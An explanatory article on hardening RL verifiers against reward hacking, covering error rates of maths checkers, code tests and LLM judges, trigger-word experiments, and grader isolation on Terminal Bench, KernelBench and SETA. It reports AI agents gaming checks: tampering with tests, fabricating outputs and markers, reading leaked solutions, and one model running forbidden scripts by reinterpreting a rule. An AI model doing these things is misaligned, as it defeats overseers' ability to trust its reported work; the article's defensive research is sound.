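# Which verifier-hardening techniques generalise across domains, and which depend on the task

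## What a verifier does and what it means for a fix to transfer

A verifier is the program or model that decides whether a piece of work by an AI system earns reward or credit. Developers use verifiers to score systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and to train systems to produce more of the work that the verifier accepts. Verifiers make mistakes, and a system under training can learn to exploit them, earning the reward without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. Hardening a verifier means changing it so that it rejects more wrong work while still accepting correct work. People have tried isolating the verifier from the system, adding tests, checking proofs by machine, combining the verdicts of several models, and having other models attack the verifier.

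It is much less clear how well any of this transfers from one kind of task to another. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier error. Only seven used actual training runs to test a defence against errors that a model can learn to trigger, and each covered one task or a few models.

### From verdicts to a trained model

*Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training language models, introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Before then, developers usually scored a model's answers with a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict human preferences. RLVR replaces the reward model with an automatic check. *Tulu 3* gave 10 points for a correct answer and 0 for any other; other work uses 1 and 0.

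The training run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the company DeepSeek-AI, shows the loop at work. The policy, which is the model under training, received a question and wrote 16 separate answers to it. The verifier gave each answer a reward. The training algorithm then compared each reward with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

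Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, and Aᵢ is its "advantage". Finally, the algorithm changed the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. DeepSeek had introduced this within-group comparison, called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It repeated the cycle for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, and also rewarded answers that followed the prescribed format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

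Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct and the verifier judges all 16 properly. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If the verifier also accepts one wrong answer, all five accepted answers get +1.48, and the update pushes the model towards the wrong answer as strongly as towards the correct ones. If the verifier accepts or rejects all 16, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

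### Verifiers for code, mathematics and medical advice

The usual verifier for a program is a set of unit tests, which are small checks that run the program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected output. A test of a sorting program might supply 3, 1, 2 and check that the output is 1, 2, 3. Some verifiers also measure speed. KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write fast programs for graphics processors, compiles the submitted program, compares its output with that of a reference program and times both programs (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026, *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*).

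In mathematics, the verifier compares the model's final answer with an answer key. For school word problems, *Tulu 3* takes the last number in the response and compares it with the key. *DeepSeek-R1* requires the model to put its answer in a marked box, which makes the answer easier to find. Neither method checks the reasoning behind the answer.

Medical advice has no answer key of that kind. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations, instead supplies a rubric for each conversation, which is a list of physician-written criteria for what a good reply contains or avoids. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gives a HealthBench example in which an emergency physician asks a clinical question and the rubric has ten criteria. A reply can fail one of them by wrongly claiming that the drug vasopressin should replace epinephrine. A judge, meaning a language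 model that serves as a verifier, checks the reply against one criterion per call and returns an explanation and a verdict of true or false. Its instructions, which *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reproduces, are to return true only if the reply meets every part of the criterion, except that the reply need not include every item in a list that opens with "such as".

The verdicts must then be combined into a single score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) calculates it by dividing the total weight of the criteria met by the total weight of all criteria. An essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and a pitfall to avoid 0.9. With one criterion of each kind, a reply that misses only the important one scores 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76. Under this formula, the mathematics check is a rubric with one criterion, "the answer matches the key", so it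 makes sense to ask whether a lesson from one domain holds in another.

### False positives, false negatives and reward hacking

A false positive is wrong work that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is correct work that it rejects. Both depend on what the designer counts as correct. If the designer cares about valid reasoning as well as the result, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive when the verifier accepts it, as Gupta and Joshi point out.

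Measured error rates vary widely between verifiers, and a simple formula links random errors to the speed of learning. But an error rate doesn't measure whether the errors are exploitable, which matters more in training. An exploitable error is a false positive whose trigger the policy can learn to produce. For example, a policy has no pattern to learn from a verifier that accepts one wrong answer in twenty at random, but if the verifier accepts any answer containing a certain phrase, the policy can learn to use that phrase, provided that it writes the phrase often enough to earn the reward and repeat it.

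Reward hacking is usually hard to observe because there is no true score to compare with the verifier's. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, studied a task where the true score was available. They trained a small model to explain why an access-control rule had allowed or blocked a request, and an exact program could compute which features of the request had determined the decision. One of their training verifiers checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to add irrelevant features, and one explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three had determined the decision. The training verifier's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

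Elsewhere researchers make do with a second measurement that the policy cannot optimise. For code this is often a held-out test, which the policy never sees and which doesn't affect its reward. For open-ended answers it is a gold judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses one judge to supply the reward during training and a stronger model from another family as the gold judge. Every 20 steps, both grade the same answers to a separate set of questions. A gap between their scores that widens during training is a sign of hacking, since a constant bias in either judge would shift all its scores by the same amount. The gold judge is still a model, so its scores are only estimates.

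### Where errors enter

Gupta and Joshi locate verifier errors at four places in the loop: the reference, answer extraction, the checker itself, and access that lets the policy alter the checker.

An answer key can be wrong, and a verifier that compares answers with it flawlessly will then reward the wrong answer. Specifications fail in the same way. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement captures the problem somebody wanted solved. A rubric can leave out what makes advice bad. When Arunkumar and colleagues deleted one rule from one of their access policies, the reference gave the wrong decision for about 10% of 124,416 possible requests, and only a comparison with the full policy could reveal the errors.

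Extraction errors occur before checking begins. Under the last-number rule, a response that states the right total and then mentions another number would fail. Differences in notation can also make a correct answer fail, because a program that compares strings of characters treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers.

Even when the reference is correct and the answer reaches the checker intact, the check itself can be wrong. Tests may cover too few inputs, and judges misread criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined 53,447 cases in which a training judge gave credit that all three stronger models on a panel refused. In about a third of these cases, the criterion had two requirements and the judge gave credit when only one was met.

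Access is a different problem, because a verifier may be correct as written and still fail if the program it checks can alter it. Zhong and colleagues report that KernelBench measured speed with a timing function that the submitted program could alter, so a slow program could pass for an extremely fast one.

Distinguishing the four is useful because repairing one can leave the others unchanged. Isolating a verifier, for example, does not correct a faulty answer key. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar problem with rubrics. After training with a strong judge, models grading by the rubric preferred the trained policy, while models grading without it preferred the policy from before training. The better judge had reduced the checker's errors but had not changed the specification.

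### Why hardening needs two measurements

A verifier that rejects everything cannot be hacked but is worthless, so any claim to have hardened a verifier needs two figures. The attack success rate is how often deliberate attempts to earn the reward without solving the task succeed. The benign solve rate is how often good-faith attempts pass.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, report both for 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of jobs that AI agents do at the command line. They used an automated search for exploits to repair the verifiers, and normally kept a repair only if legitimate solutions still passed. In one variant they skipped that check. The figures below are for Claude Opus 5 as attacker and as honest solver, and the attacker could see the verifier's source code. The last row is hypothetical.

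| Verifier | Attack success rate | Benign solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Repaired, with validation | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Repaired, without validation | 57.5% | 71.2% |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 0% |

The useless verifier ranks first on the attack column alone, and the one without validation ranks second. The second column shows that the verifier without validation also rejects about a fifth of all honest attempts.

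The benign solve rate depends on the solver's skill, so only a comparison of the same solver before and after the repair is informative. Zeng and colleagues count a benign attempt as solved whenever the verifier accepts it, without separately checking the work. A small drop may therefore mean that the verifier has begun to reject correct solutions, or that it has stopped accepting honest but wrong ones. They are stricter about attacks, counting an attempt only if a judge confirms that it was a hack.

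An attack success rate also means little unless the reader knows what information the attacker had. In an unhinted attack, the model receives only the task and an instruction to cheat. A hinted attack adds descriptions of known exploit types. A verifier-aware attack adds the verifier's source code instead. On KernelBench after hardening, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of its unhinted or hinted attempts, but in 81.1% of its verifier-aware attempts.

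### Three senses of transfer

When researchers write that a hardening technique generalises, they may mean any of three things.

A method transfers when its procedure works in a new domain. For instance, Zeng and colleagues ran their search-and-repair procedure on Terminal Bench and then on KernelBench's graphics programs, and it lowered the success of verifier-aware attacks in both.

A fix transfers if the repaired verifier also works on new tasks or against new attackers. After Zhong and colleagues repaired a KernelBench verifier using only the weaker Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate of unhinted attacks by the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 61% to 0%.

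Transfer to the model means that the trained policy behaves better elsewhere. Mahmoud and colleagues trained one policy on medical questions with a strong judge and another with a weak judge. On HealthBench, a separate benchmark, the first policy kept improving until the end of training, while the second peaked at step 200 and then declined.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another, because a method can be applied in a new domain even when the fixes it produced elsewhere don't carry over. The hundred KernelBench tasks that Zhong and colleagues hardened all share the same checking code, so a fix made for one task also worked for the rest, and the final verifier for one task consisted entirely of code written for others. The same method also ran on Terminal Bench, where tasks share much less code, but the success rate of hinted attacks there fell only from 50% to 39%.

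A fix that holds does not necessarily produce a better model. Zeng and colleagues did not train a policy on their hardened tasks and leave the effect on training to future work. That effect could be small. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that verifier errors have little effect on training in some studies, while training amplifies them in others. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, leaky programming tests inflated the training reward while accuracy on held-out tests barely changed. Better tests would have corrected the training reward but probably would not have changed the model much.

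The inference also fails in the other direction, since a policy may behave well only because it never found the hole. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a test harness that the policy could overwrite. The experimenters first trained six models on examples, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of them, both Qwen models, began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B hacked little or not at all, so anyone who tested the harness with that model alone would have concluded that the harness was sound.

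## How often verifiers err, and which errors a model can exploit

Rule-based checkers for mathematics err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while test suites for code and language-model judges err mostly by accepting wrong ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured three widely used maths checkers, and *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measured four configurations of such checkers. For the other verifier types, Gupta and Joshi collect results by Rajan on code, by El Mansouri and colleagues on reward models, and by Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems.

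| Verifier | Usual error | Measurement | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based maths checker | Rejects correct answers | Huang and colleagues: rejected 5% to 22% of correct answers, while at least 99% of accepted answers were correct | Xin: one checker accepted answers that were off by one, if the right answer was 10,000 or more |
| Test suite | Accepts wrong programs | Rajan: an attacker found a wrong patch that passed on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark | Rajan: 61.9% of the repair tests that a language model wrote were defective and rejected the correct patch |
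| Language-model judge | Accepts wrong answers | Cai and colleagues: accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones | El Mansouri and colleagues: the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones |

The percentages can't be compared across rows. Rajan's 28.5% is the share of tasks for which a deliberate search found a wrong patch that passed, while the maths figures are shares of ordinary answers. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the exceptions that the direction of error depends more on what a verifier checks and who wrote it than on its type. The access-control verifier that accepted irrelevant features is another exception, since it was an exact program.

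### Maths answer checkers

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four maths training sets and collected two model answers to each question. GPT-4o labelled whether each answer matched the answer key, and on a sample of 1,000 its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 means perfect agreement). The table gives results for answers from one strong open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Each cell shows precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct), then recall (the share of correct answers that the checker accepts). The false-negative rate is 1 minus recall. The last column comes from a separate set of general-science questions.

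| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.86 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 1.00 / 0.78 | 1.00 / 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 1.00 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.94 | 1.00 / 0.94 | 1.00 / 0.86 | 1.00 / 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 1.00 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.94 | 1.00 / 0.95 | 0.99 / 0.88 | 0.98 / 0.47 |

The VERL checker mainly compares strings of characters. The other two can interpret LaTeX, the notation in which models write formulas, and they reject fewer correct answers. Rule-based checking still rejected an answer of 45° where the key had π/4. Science answers vary more in form, with units and phrases as well as numbers, and even the best checker rejected 42% of correct answers in science. The rules therefore carried over poorly from mathematics to science, although they hardly ever accepted a wrong answer in either.

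A checker with near-perfect precision can still accept a notable share of the wrong answers, because precision depends partly on how many answers were right to begin with. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are correct and a checker has a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 0.99. It accepts 792 correct answers and 8 of the 100 wrong ones, so its false-positive rate is 8%.

According to Gupta and Joshi, Xu and colleagues examined 226,000 answers that a rule checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. Xin appears to cite the same figure as a false-negative rate of about 38%, but a false-negative rate would be the share of correct answers that the checker rejected.

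Xin needed no human or model to label answers, because the audit used rewritten answers already known to be right or wrong. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that left the mathematics unchanged, for example by adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal, so any rejection was a false negative. Other rewrites changed the meaning, so any acceptance was a false positive. The audit produced 307,420 verdicts.

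Of the four configurations, a string normaliser from the DeepSeekMath project accepted the most equivalent rewrites, at 95.2%. A three-stage checker, which tries exact, then numeric, then symbolic comparison, accepted 87.3%. Math-Verify, the Hugging Face library, accepted 79.9% with its default LaTeX setting and 53.8% when Xin restricted it to plain expressions. The two settings disagreed on 49.9% of rewrites, so a benchmark score can depend heavily on a setting that papers seldom report.

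In Xin's audit, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify's default setting, which could accept an expression and then reject the same expression with a full stop after it. Earlier work had attributed such failures to the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. Errors caused by spaces and punctuation are easy to fix, and the fix should help wherever a program compares short answers, though Xin did not test it in other domains. The three-stage checker needs a different fix, because its only failures were the 12.7% of equivalent rewrites on which it returned no verdict. It accepted all the others.

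A model would not necessarily lose 46% of its deserved rewards under the worst setting, because models don't produce these rewrites at the rates in the audit. Xin also scored each configuration only on the answer forms it is meant to handle, so the test sets differed, ranging from 22,953 to 31,266 rewrites.

The three-stage checker accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference, so it rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more. The average false-positive rate on these answers, 16.0%, does not show that the errors depended on the size of the reference.

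### How errors scale the learning signal

Reward teaches a model something only if correct answers earn more of it than wrong ones. Suppose that a verifier's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. If its false-positive rate is a and its false-negative rate is b, a wrong answer earns an average reward of a and a correct one an average of 1 − b. The gap between them is

J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

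Let r* be the true reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Cai and colleagues prove that the expected reward is a + J × r*. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, which cancels a because it is the same for every answer. This leaves J times the difference that a perfect verifier would give. When J is between 0 and 1, random errors therefore shrink the expected update but don't change its direction. The verifier is perfect at J = 1, its verdicts carry no information at J = 0, and it rewards wrong answers more often than correct ones when J is below 0.

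On MATH-500, as Gupta and Joshi report, Cai and colleagues' rule checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. With the language-model verifier's rates from the table above, the two values are:

- Rule checker: J = 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896
- Language-model verifier: J = 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502

The language-model verifier gives 56% as much signal per update, so a model would need roughly 1.8 times as many updates to make the same progress. Consistent with this, all four models that Cai and colleagues trained had lower average scores on six maths benchmarks with direct rewards from a judge than with rewards from a rule checker.

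The factor is exact only for an algorithm that subtracts the mean and does nothing else. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which verifier errors change too. If a quarter of the answers in a large group are correct, the standard deviation is 0.43 with a perfect verifier and 0.50 with the language-model verifier. Dividing by the larger value reduces the signal from 0.50 to about 0.44 of the size it would have with a perfect verifier. With the rule checker, the signal is 0.93 of that size after the division.

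### Where J misleads

Two verifiers with the same J can train models of different quality. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Rad and colleagues on code generation in which both verifiers had a J of 0.3. The model's final score was 16.0 when most of the verifier's errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. With no verifier errors, it was 20.8.

The effect of verifier errors also depends on the model. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes J equal to 0.2, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, although the resulting J of 0.4 should only have slowed learning. Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, so that J was 0, and its MATH-500 accuracy still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama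 and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers dispute the cause, but one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark, since it could complete 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of their text. A gain on MATH-500 with that model is therefore weak evidence that a verifier works.

J also doesn't measure how errors cluster. A checker that rejects a random tenth of correct answers slows learning a little on every question. J is the same, if the questions are equally easy, for a checker that rejects all correct answers to a tenth of the questions, perhaps because their answer keys use an odd notation. But the model then learns nothing from those questions, because every answer to them earns 0. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures across eight answers to the same question, although shared difficulty may explain part of it.

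The most serious problem is that J treats the error rates as fixed, whereas the rate of an exploitable error can rise during training.

### Random and exploitable errors in a controlled experiment

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of random and exploitable errors by starting with a perfect verifier and adding one kind of error at a time. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, so a program could compute the right answer exactly. They trained two models for 500 steps with each kind of error. The table shows how often a single attempt was correct on new questions. Before training, the figures were 20.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.2% for OLMo3-7B.

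| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
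| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Even large random errors did limited damage. The rule against the LaTeX bracket was as systematic as the word triggers but did almost no harm, because the models could avoid the bracket and still solve the problem.

The two trigger words had different effects because models wrote different things alongside them. Models that learned to write "Certainly" put it in front of mostly sound working. Soon nearly every answer earned the reward, so the advantages vanished and accuracy stopped rising. Models that learned to write "python" also wrote code, which they couldn't run, and made up its output. The verifier rewarded these guesses, and the models unlearned the arithmetic.

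Egashira and colleagues measured this association by averaging the advantage, under the perfect verifier, of the answers that contained the trigger. They call this average the conditional advantage, and a negative value means that those answers tend to be worse than the rest. They trained OLMo models with about 60 three-word triggers. The phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers at the start and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. Training with this trigger led the model to repeat its instructions instead of answering, and the true reward ended at 0.02. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of answers. The model stopped using it, and the true reward reached 0.89.

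The models also did not exploit the "python" trigger when it worked only half the time, and training was close to normal with a slight delay. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to a conditional advantage that was too low. That can't be the whole explanation, because conditional advantage is calculated from the perfect verifier and does not depend on how often the trigger works. A likelier reason is that correct answers were always rewarded, while the trigger was rewarded only half the time. If so, a repair that catches an exploit some of the time may be enough, as long as the model can learn to solve the task without the exploit.

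A verifier's J at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. When Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept near-misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors than when it accepted them on both sides, yet the models ended up worse. In another run, the verifier rejected every answer in English, which put its false-negative rate close to 100% and its J close to 0, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the task.

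The three-stage checker in Xin's audit uses a tolerance of 0.01%. When Egashira and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, that tolerance was enough to make training plateau, and every larger one they tried led to collapse. On a school problem whose answer is the whole number 12, the same tolerance would let no wrong whole number through, so whether a model can exploit it depends on the task.

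The same instruction-tuned model never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger had no effect on it. The contrast between random and exploitable errors held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but all the runs used one arithmetic task and errors designed by the experimenters. Natural errors can also be exploited. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a judge that became more accurate on fixed answers, but a policy hacked it during training.

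### How errors change as the policy improves

Even without hacking, a verifier can miss more errors as the model it judges gets stronger. *Variation in Verification* (2025) studied judges that see a problem and a solution but have no answer key, using 15 models on mathematics, factual questions and reasoning in ordinary language. According to Gupta and Joshi, as the models that wrote the solutions got stronger, a verifier's true-negative rate (the share of wrong answers it rejects) fell from 0.68 to 0.17, so its false-positive rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83. With a true-negative rate of 0.17, J, which is the true-negative rate minus the false-negative rate, can be at most 0.17, even if the verifier accepts every correct answer.

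The verifier rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. The false negatives on hard problems matter because those are the problems a policy has most to learn from once it has mastered the easy ones.

These figures compare different models, not stages in the training of one, and the judges had no answer key. It is much less certain that verifiers with a key deteriorate in the same way. Huang and colleagues found that the Hugging Face checker's recall was lower for stronger models, averaging 0.92 for two long-reasoning models. They suggest this is because only strong models solve the problems whose answers have complicated forms. But in the experiment with leaky programming tests that Gupta and Joshi review, false positives did not increase over 800 steps.

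An audit on a fixed set of answers therefore measures the verifier's error rates only for the model that wrote them. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false positives and false negatives separately, on the policy's own answers, at the start and end of training. A verifier with an error rate as unstable as the one above could pass an audit before training and fail by the end.

The training reward can't replace such an audit. Suppose a verifier accepts 40% of a policy's answers and a tenth of those are wrong, so 36% of all answers are correct. If it later accepts 60% and half of those are wrong, the reward has risen by 20 percentage points while the share of correct answers has fallen to 30%. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the training record can't reveal whether accepted answers are correct, even if it includes every answer, verdict and gradient.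 They compare a case where all accepted answers are correct with one where some are wrong. The verifier returns the same verdicts in both, so training proceeds identically and leaves the same record. The proof assumes the reader of the record has no other information about correctness, so a person who recognises nonsense in the answers can still spot the problem.

Someone or something else therefore has to check a sample of accepted answers, and how often depends on the error. Egashira and colleagues tested this by alternating their faulty verifiers with the perfect one. Using the perfect verifier on one step in ten mostly removed the plateaus, but they had to use it on every second step to prevent the collapse caused by the trigger "python". In most cases the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

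## Isolating the verifier and limiting what the model can submit

Many exploitable errors exist only because the model can reach the verifier. In a typical coding environment, the model works in the same container (a self-contained software environment with its own files) where the tests later run, so it can change the tests, the programs that run them or the files they read. Isolation puts the verifier out of the model's reach but doesn't improve the tests, so its value in a given domain depends on how many exploits there involve tampering.

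### Grading in a fresh container

Zeng and colleagues automate isolation, so that nobody has to decide by hand what each task's verifier should receive. Their software works in four steps:

1. It runs the task's reference solution in a throwaway container and compares the files afterwards with an untouched copy. The changes, together with the file paths that the tests mention, show where a solution leaves its work.
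2. It discards temporary files and other by-products and puts the remaining paths in a list called the output specification.
3. When an agent finishes the task, the software copies only the listed files into a fresh container, which it builds from the untouched copy.
4. It runs the tests there.

The agent's changes to other files in its own container do not affect the grade. Before using a converted task, Zeng and colleagues also check that a model given the reference solution as a hint can still solve it.

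The first output specification is deliberately broad and usually includes the whole working directory, because correct work fails if a file it needs is missing. But a broad specification can also include files the agent has tampered with. One Terminal Bench task asks for a bug fix in Astropy, an astronomy library. The whole working directory was copied into the fresh container, so the agent's test files could replace the real ones. A later repair copied only the file that needed fixing and kept the tests on the verifier's side.

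The list of files a model can submit can also be too short. In a task that asks for an image classifier, a proposed repair cut the list to the expected outputs, and all 11 stored solutions still passed. A new solver then wrote a legitimate program that depended on one more file. The program failed because that file was not submitted, and the repair went back for revision. Testing a list against stored solutions is therefore not enough, since honest programmers organise their files in different ways.

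### Results on three benchmarks

The table shows the effect of separation alone, before anyone fixed particular exploits. SETA is a large collection of automatically generated command-line tasks. The figures are shares of individual attempts by Claude Opus 5.

| Benchmark | Unhinted attack | Hinted attack | Verifier-aware attack | Benign solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench (102 tasks) | 69.9% → 30.1% | 95.4% → 18.3% | 99.3% → 96.1% | 93.1% → 94.4% |
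| KernelBench (53 tasks) | 93.1% → 3.1% | 67.9% → 3.8% | 98.1% → 92.5% | 98.7% → 100.0% |
| SETA (155 tasks) | 90.1% → 62.8% | 98.7% → 39.1% | 98.9% → 95.1% | 95.3% → 96.3% |

The method transferred in the sense that it ran on all three benchmarks and did little to reduce honest solving. Across the three models that Zeng and colleagues tested, the benign solve rate fell by at most 3 percentage points, for GPT-5.6 Sol on SETA. They chose Terminal Bench and SETA tasks already known to be hackable, so the starting hack rates overstate how hackable those benchmarks are as a whole.

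The reduction in attacks was much less uniform. Separation removed nearly all successful unhinted attacks on KernelBench, more than half on Terminal Bench and less than a third on SETA. Part of the difference comes from the set-up. On KernelBench, separation also included a timer outside the process that runs the submitted program. An attack there counted only if the reported speedup was at least tenfold, so the figures would omit an exploit that survived separation but produced a threefold speedup.

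The rest probably depends on what the tests check, although Zeng and colleagues did not test this directly. KernelBench compares a program's numerical output with a reference, which is hard to match without doing the computation unless the program can reach the stored results or the checking code. Separation removes much of that access. Many SETA tests instead look for evidence of the work, such as a file or a log entry, which an agent can fabricate in the files it submits. Zeng and colleagues inspected 11 SETA tasks and found fabricated reports, synthetic media and "recovered" files that contained only the expected marker, all of which passed shallow checks.

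The effect also depends on the attacker. Gemini 3.1 Pro's unhinted success on Terminal Bench fell only from 23.2% to 19.9%, which suggests that most of its successful attacks did not rely on tampering.

The hinted results overstate how much protection separation gives. All eight hints for Terminal Bench and SETA describe interference with the grading programs or scripts, and separation gives the verifier its own copies of these. The fall from 95.4% to 18.3% therefore shows mainly that separation blocks the attacks it targets. After separation, Opus 5 succeeded more often on Terminal Bench without hints than with them, so the hints seem to have hindered it. Zeng and colleagues suggest that fixed hints become less relevant once the environment changes. If so, a low hinted rate may reflect outdated hints as much as a sound verifier.

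Separation did very little to stop attackers that could read the verifier's code. At least one of Opus 5's three verifier-aware attempts still succeeded on 99.0% of Terminal Bench tasks. With separation, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on Terminal Bench rose from 82.4% to 89.9%, and Gemini's on KernelBench rose from 64.2% to 74.2%. One possible reason is that the attacker also received the output specification, which shows which files can affect the grade. The verifier's code shows what the tests fail to check, and an attacker can exploit those gaps through the files it is allowed to submit.

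Even so, separation made later repairs far more effective. After separation, the full method runs up to 15 rounds of automated attack and repair, which can change the output specification as well as the tests. The table compares versions of the method on Terminal Bench, again with Opus 5 as the attacker.

| Version | Unhinted attack | Hinted attack | Verifier-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation only | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
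| Repair only | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% |
| Both, with a fixed output specification | 24.2% | 14.1% | 86.6% |
| Full method | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Unhinted attacks succeeded slightly more often with the repairs alone than with separation alone, probably because a shared container offers many ways to tamper and each repair blocks only some of them. The output specification is also worth repairing, since verifier-aware attacks still succeeded 86.6% of the time when it was frozen (third row).

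Zhong and colleagues did not isolate the verifier before starting their earlier repair loop, but the loop could still introduce isolation as a repair. Their example is running KernelBench's reference program and the submission in separate processes.

### Keeping answers away from the agent

Isolation must also limit what the agent can read, because an agent that finds the tests or a reference solution can pass without tampering with anything.

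Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, measured how often agents open exposed solutions and tests when nobody asks them to cheat. They planted a folder containing the solution and tests in 89 Terminal Bench tasks, added a notice about its contents and logged every access. With the ordinary task prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. With a general warning against exploiting vulnerabilities, Sol's rate fell to 15.9%, while Gemini's was higher, at 59.8%. When the prompt prohibited reading the folder, Sol never opened the files, but Gemini still did in 16.3% of runs. In one run under that prohibition, GLM-5.2 executed the scripts in the folder, reasoning that the rule only covered reading them.

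Instructions are therefore a poor substitute for isolation. The most effective prohibition named the folder, but a designer who knows which folder has leaked can remove it. The figures count access, which is not always concealed cheating. In one run, Opus 5 reported that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested removal and other measures on 13 models. The tasks covered data processing, log analysis, program optimisation and the reconstruction of damaged datasets. These agents were also not told to cheat, so the rates below cannot be compared with attack success rates.

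| Measure | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Protected grader and files, strict output format | 3.8% |
| Restricted file access | 4.1% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Randomised intermediate outputs | 5.2% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The first two measures are forms of isolation, and each removed about 40% of exploits by itself. They can't prevent every exploit, because the most common one was to fabricate intermediate results or skip required steps, which an agent can often do without touching the grader. Verifying each step addresses that more directly.

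Some of the reduction is automatic, because Thaman counts reading a leaked answer file as an exploit, and removing the file makes that impossible. Task success barely changed, from 83.2% before hardening to 82.8% after, which is more informative because it means the agents could still do the work honestly. In one case, OpenAI's o3 copied answers from a leaked file, then solved the task properly once Thaman removed the file. But the results are averages over all tasks, so they don't show whether the measures worked equally well for log analysis and program optimisation.

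The verifier may still need to be isolated on hard tasks even if a model behaves well on easy ones. When Thaman made the honest solution harder but left the opportunities for cheating unchanged, all 13 models exploited them more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5's exploit rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, though that increase is not statistically significant on its own. Roth and colleagues also found more hacking on harder tasks.

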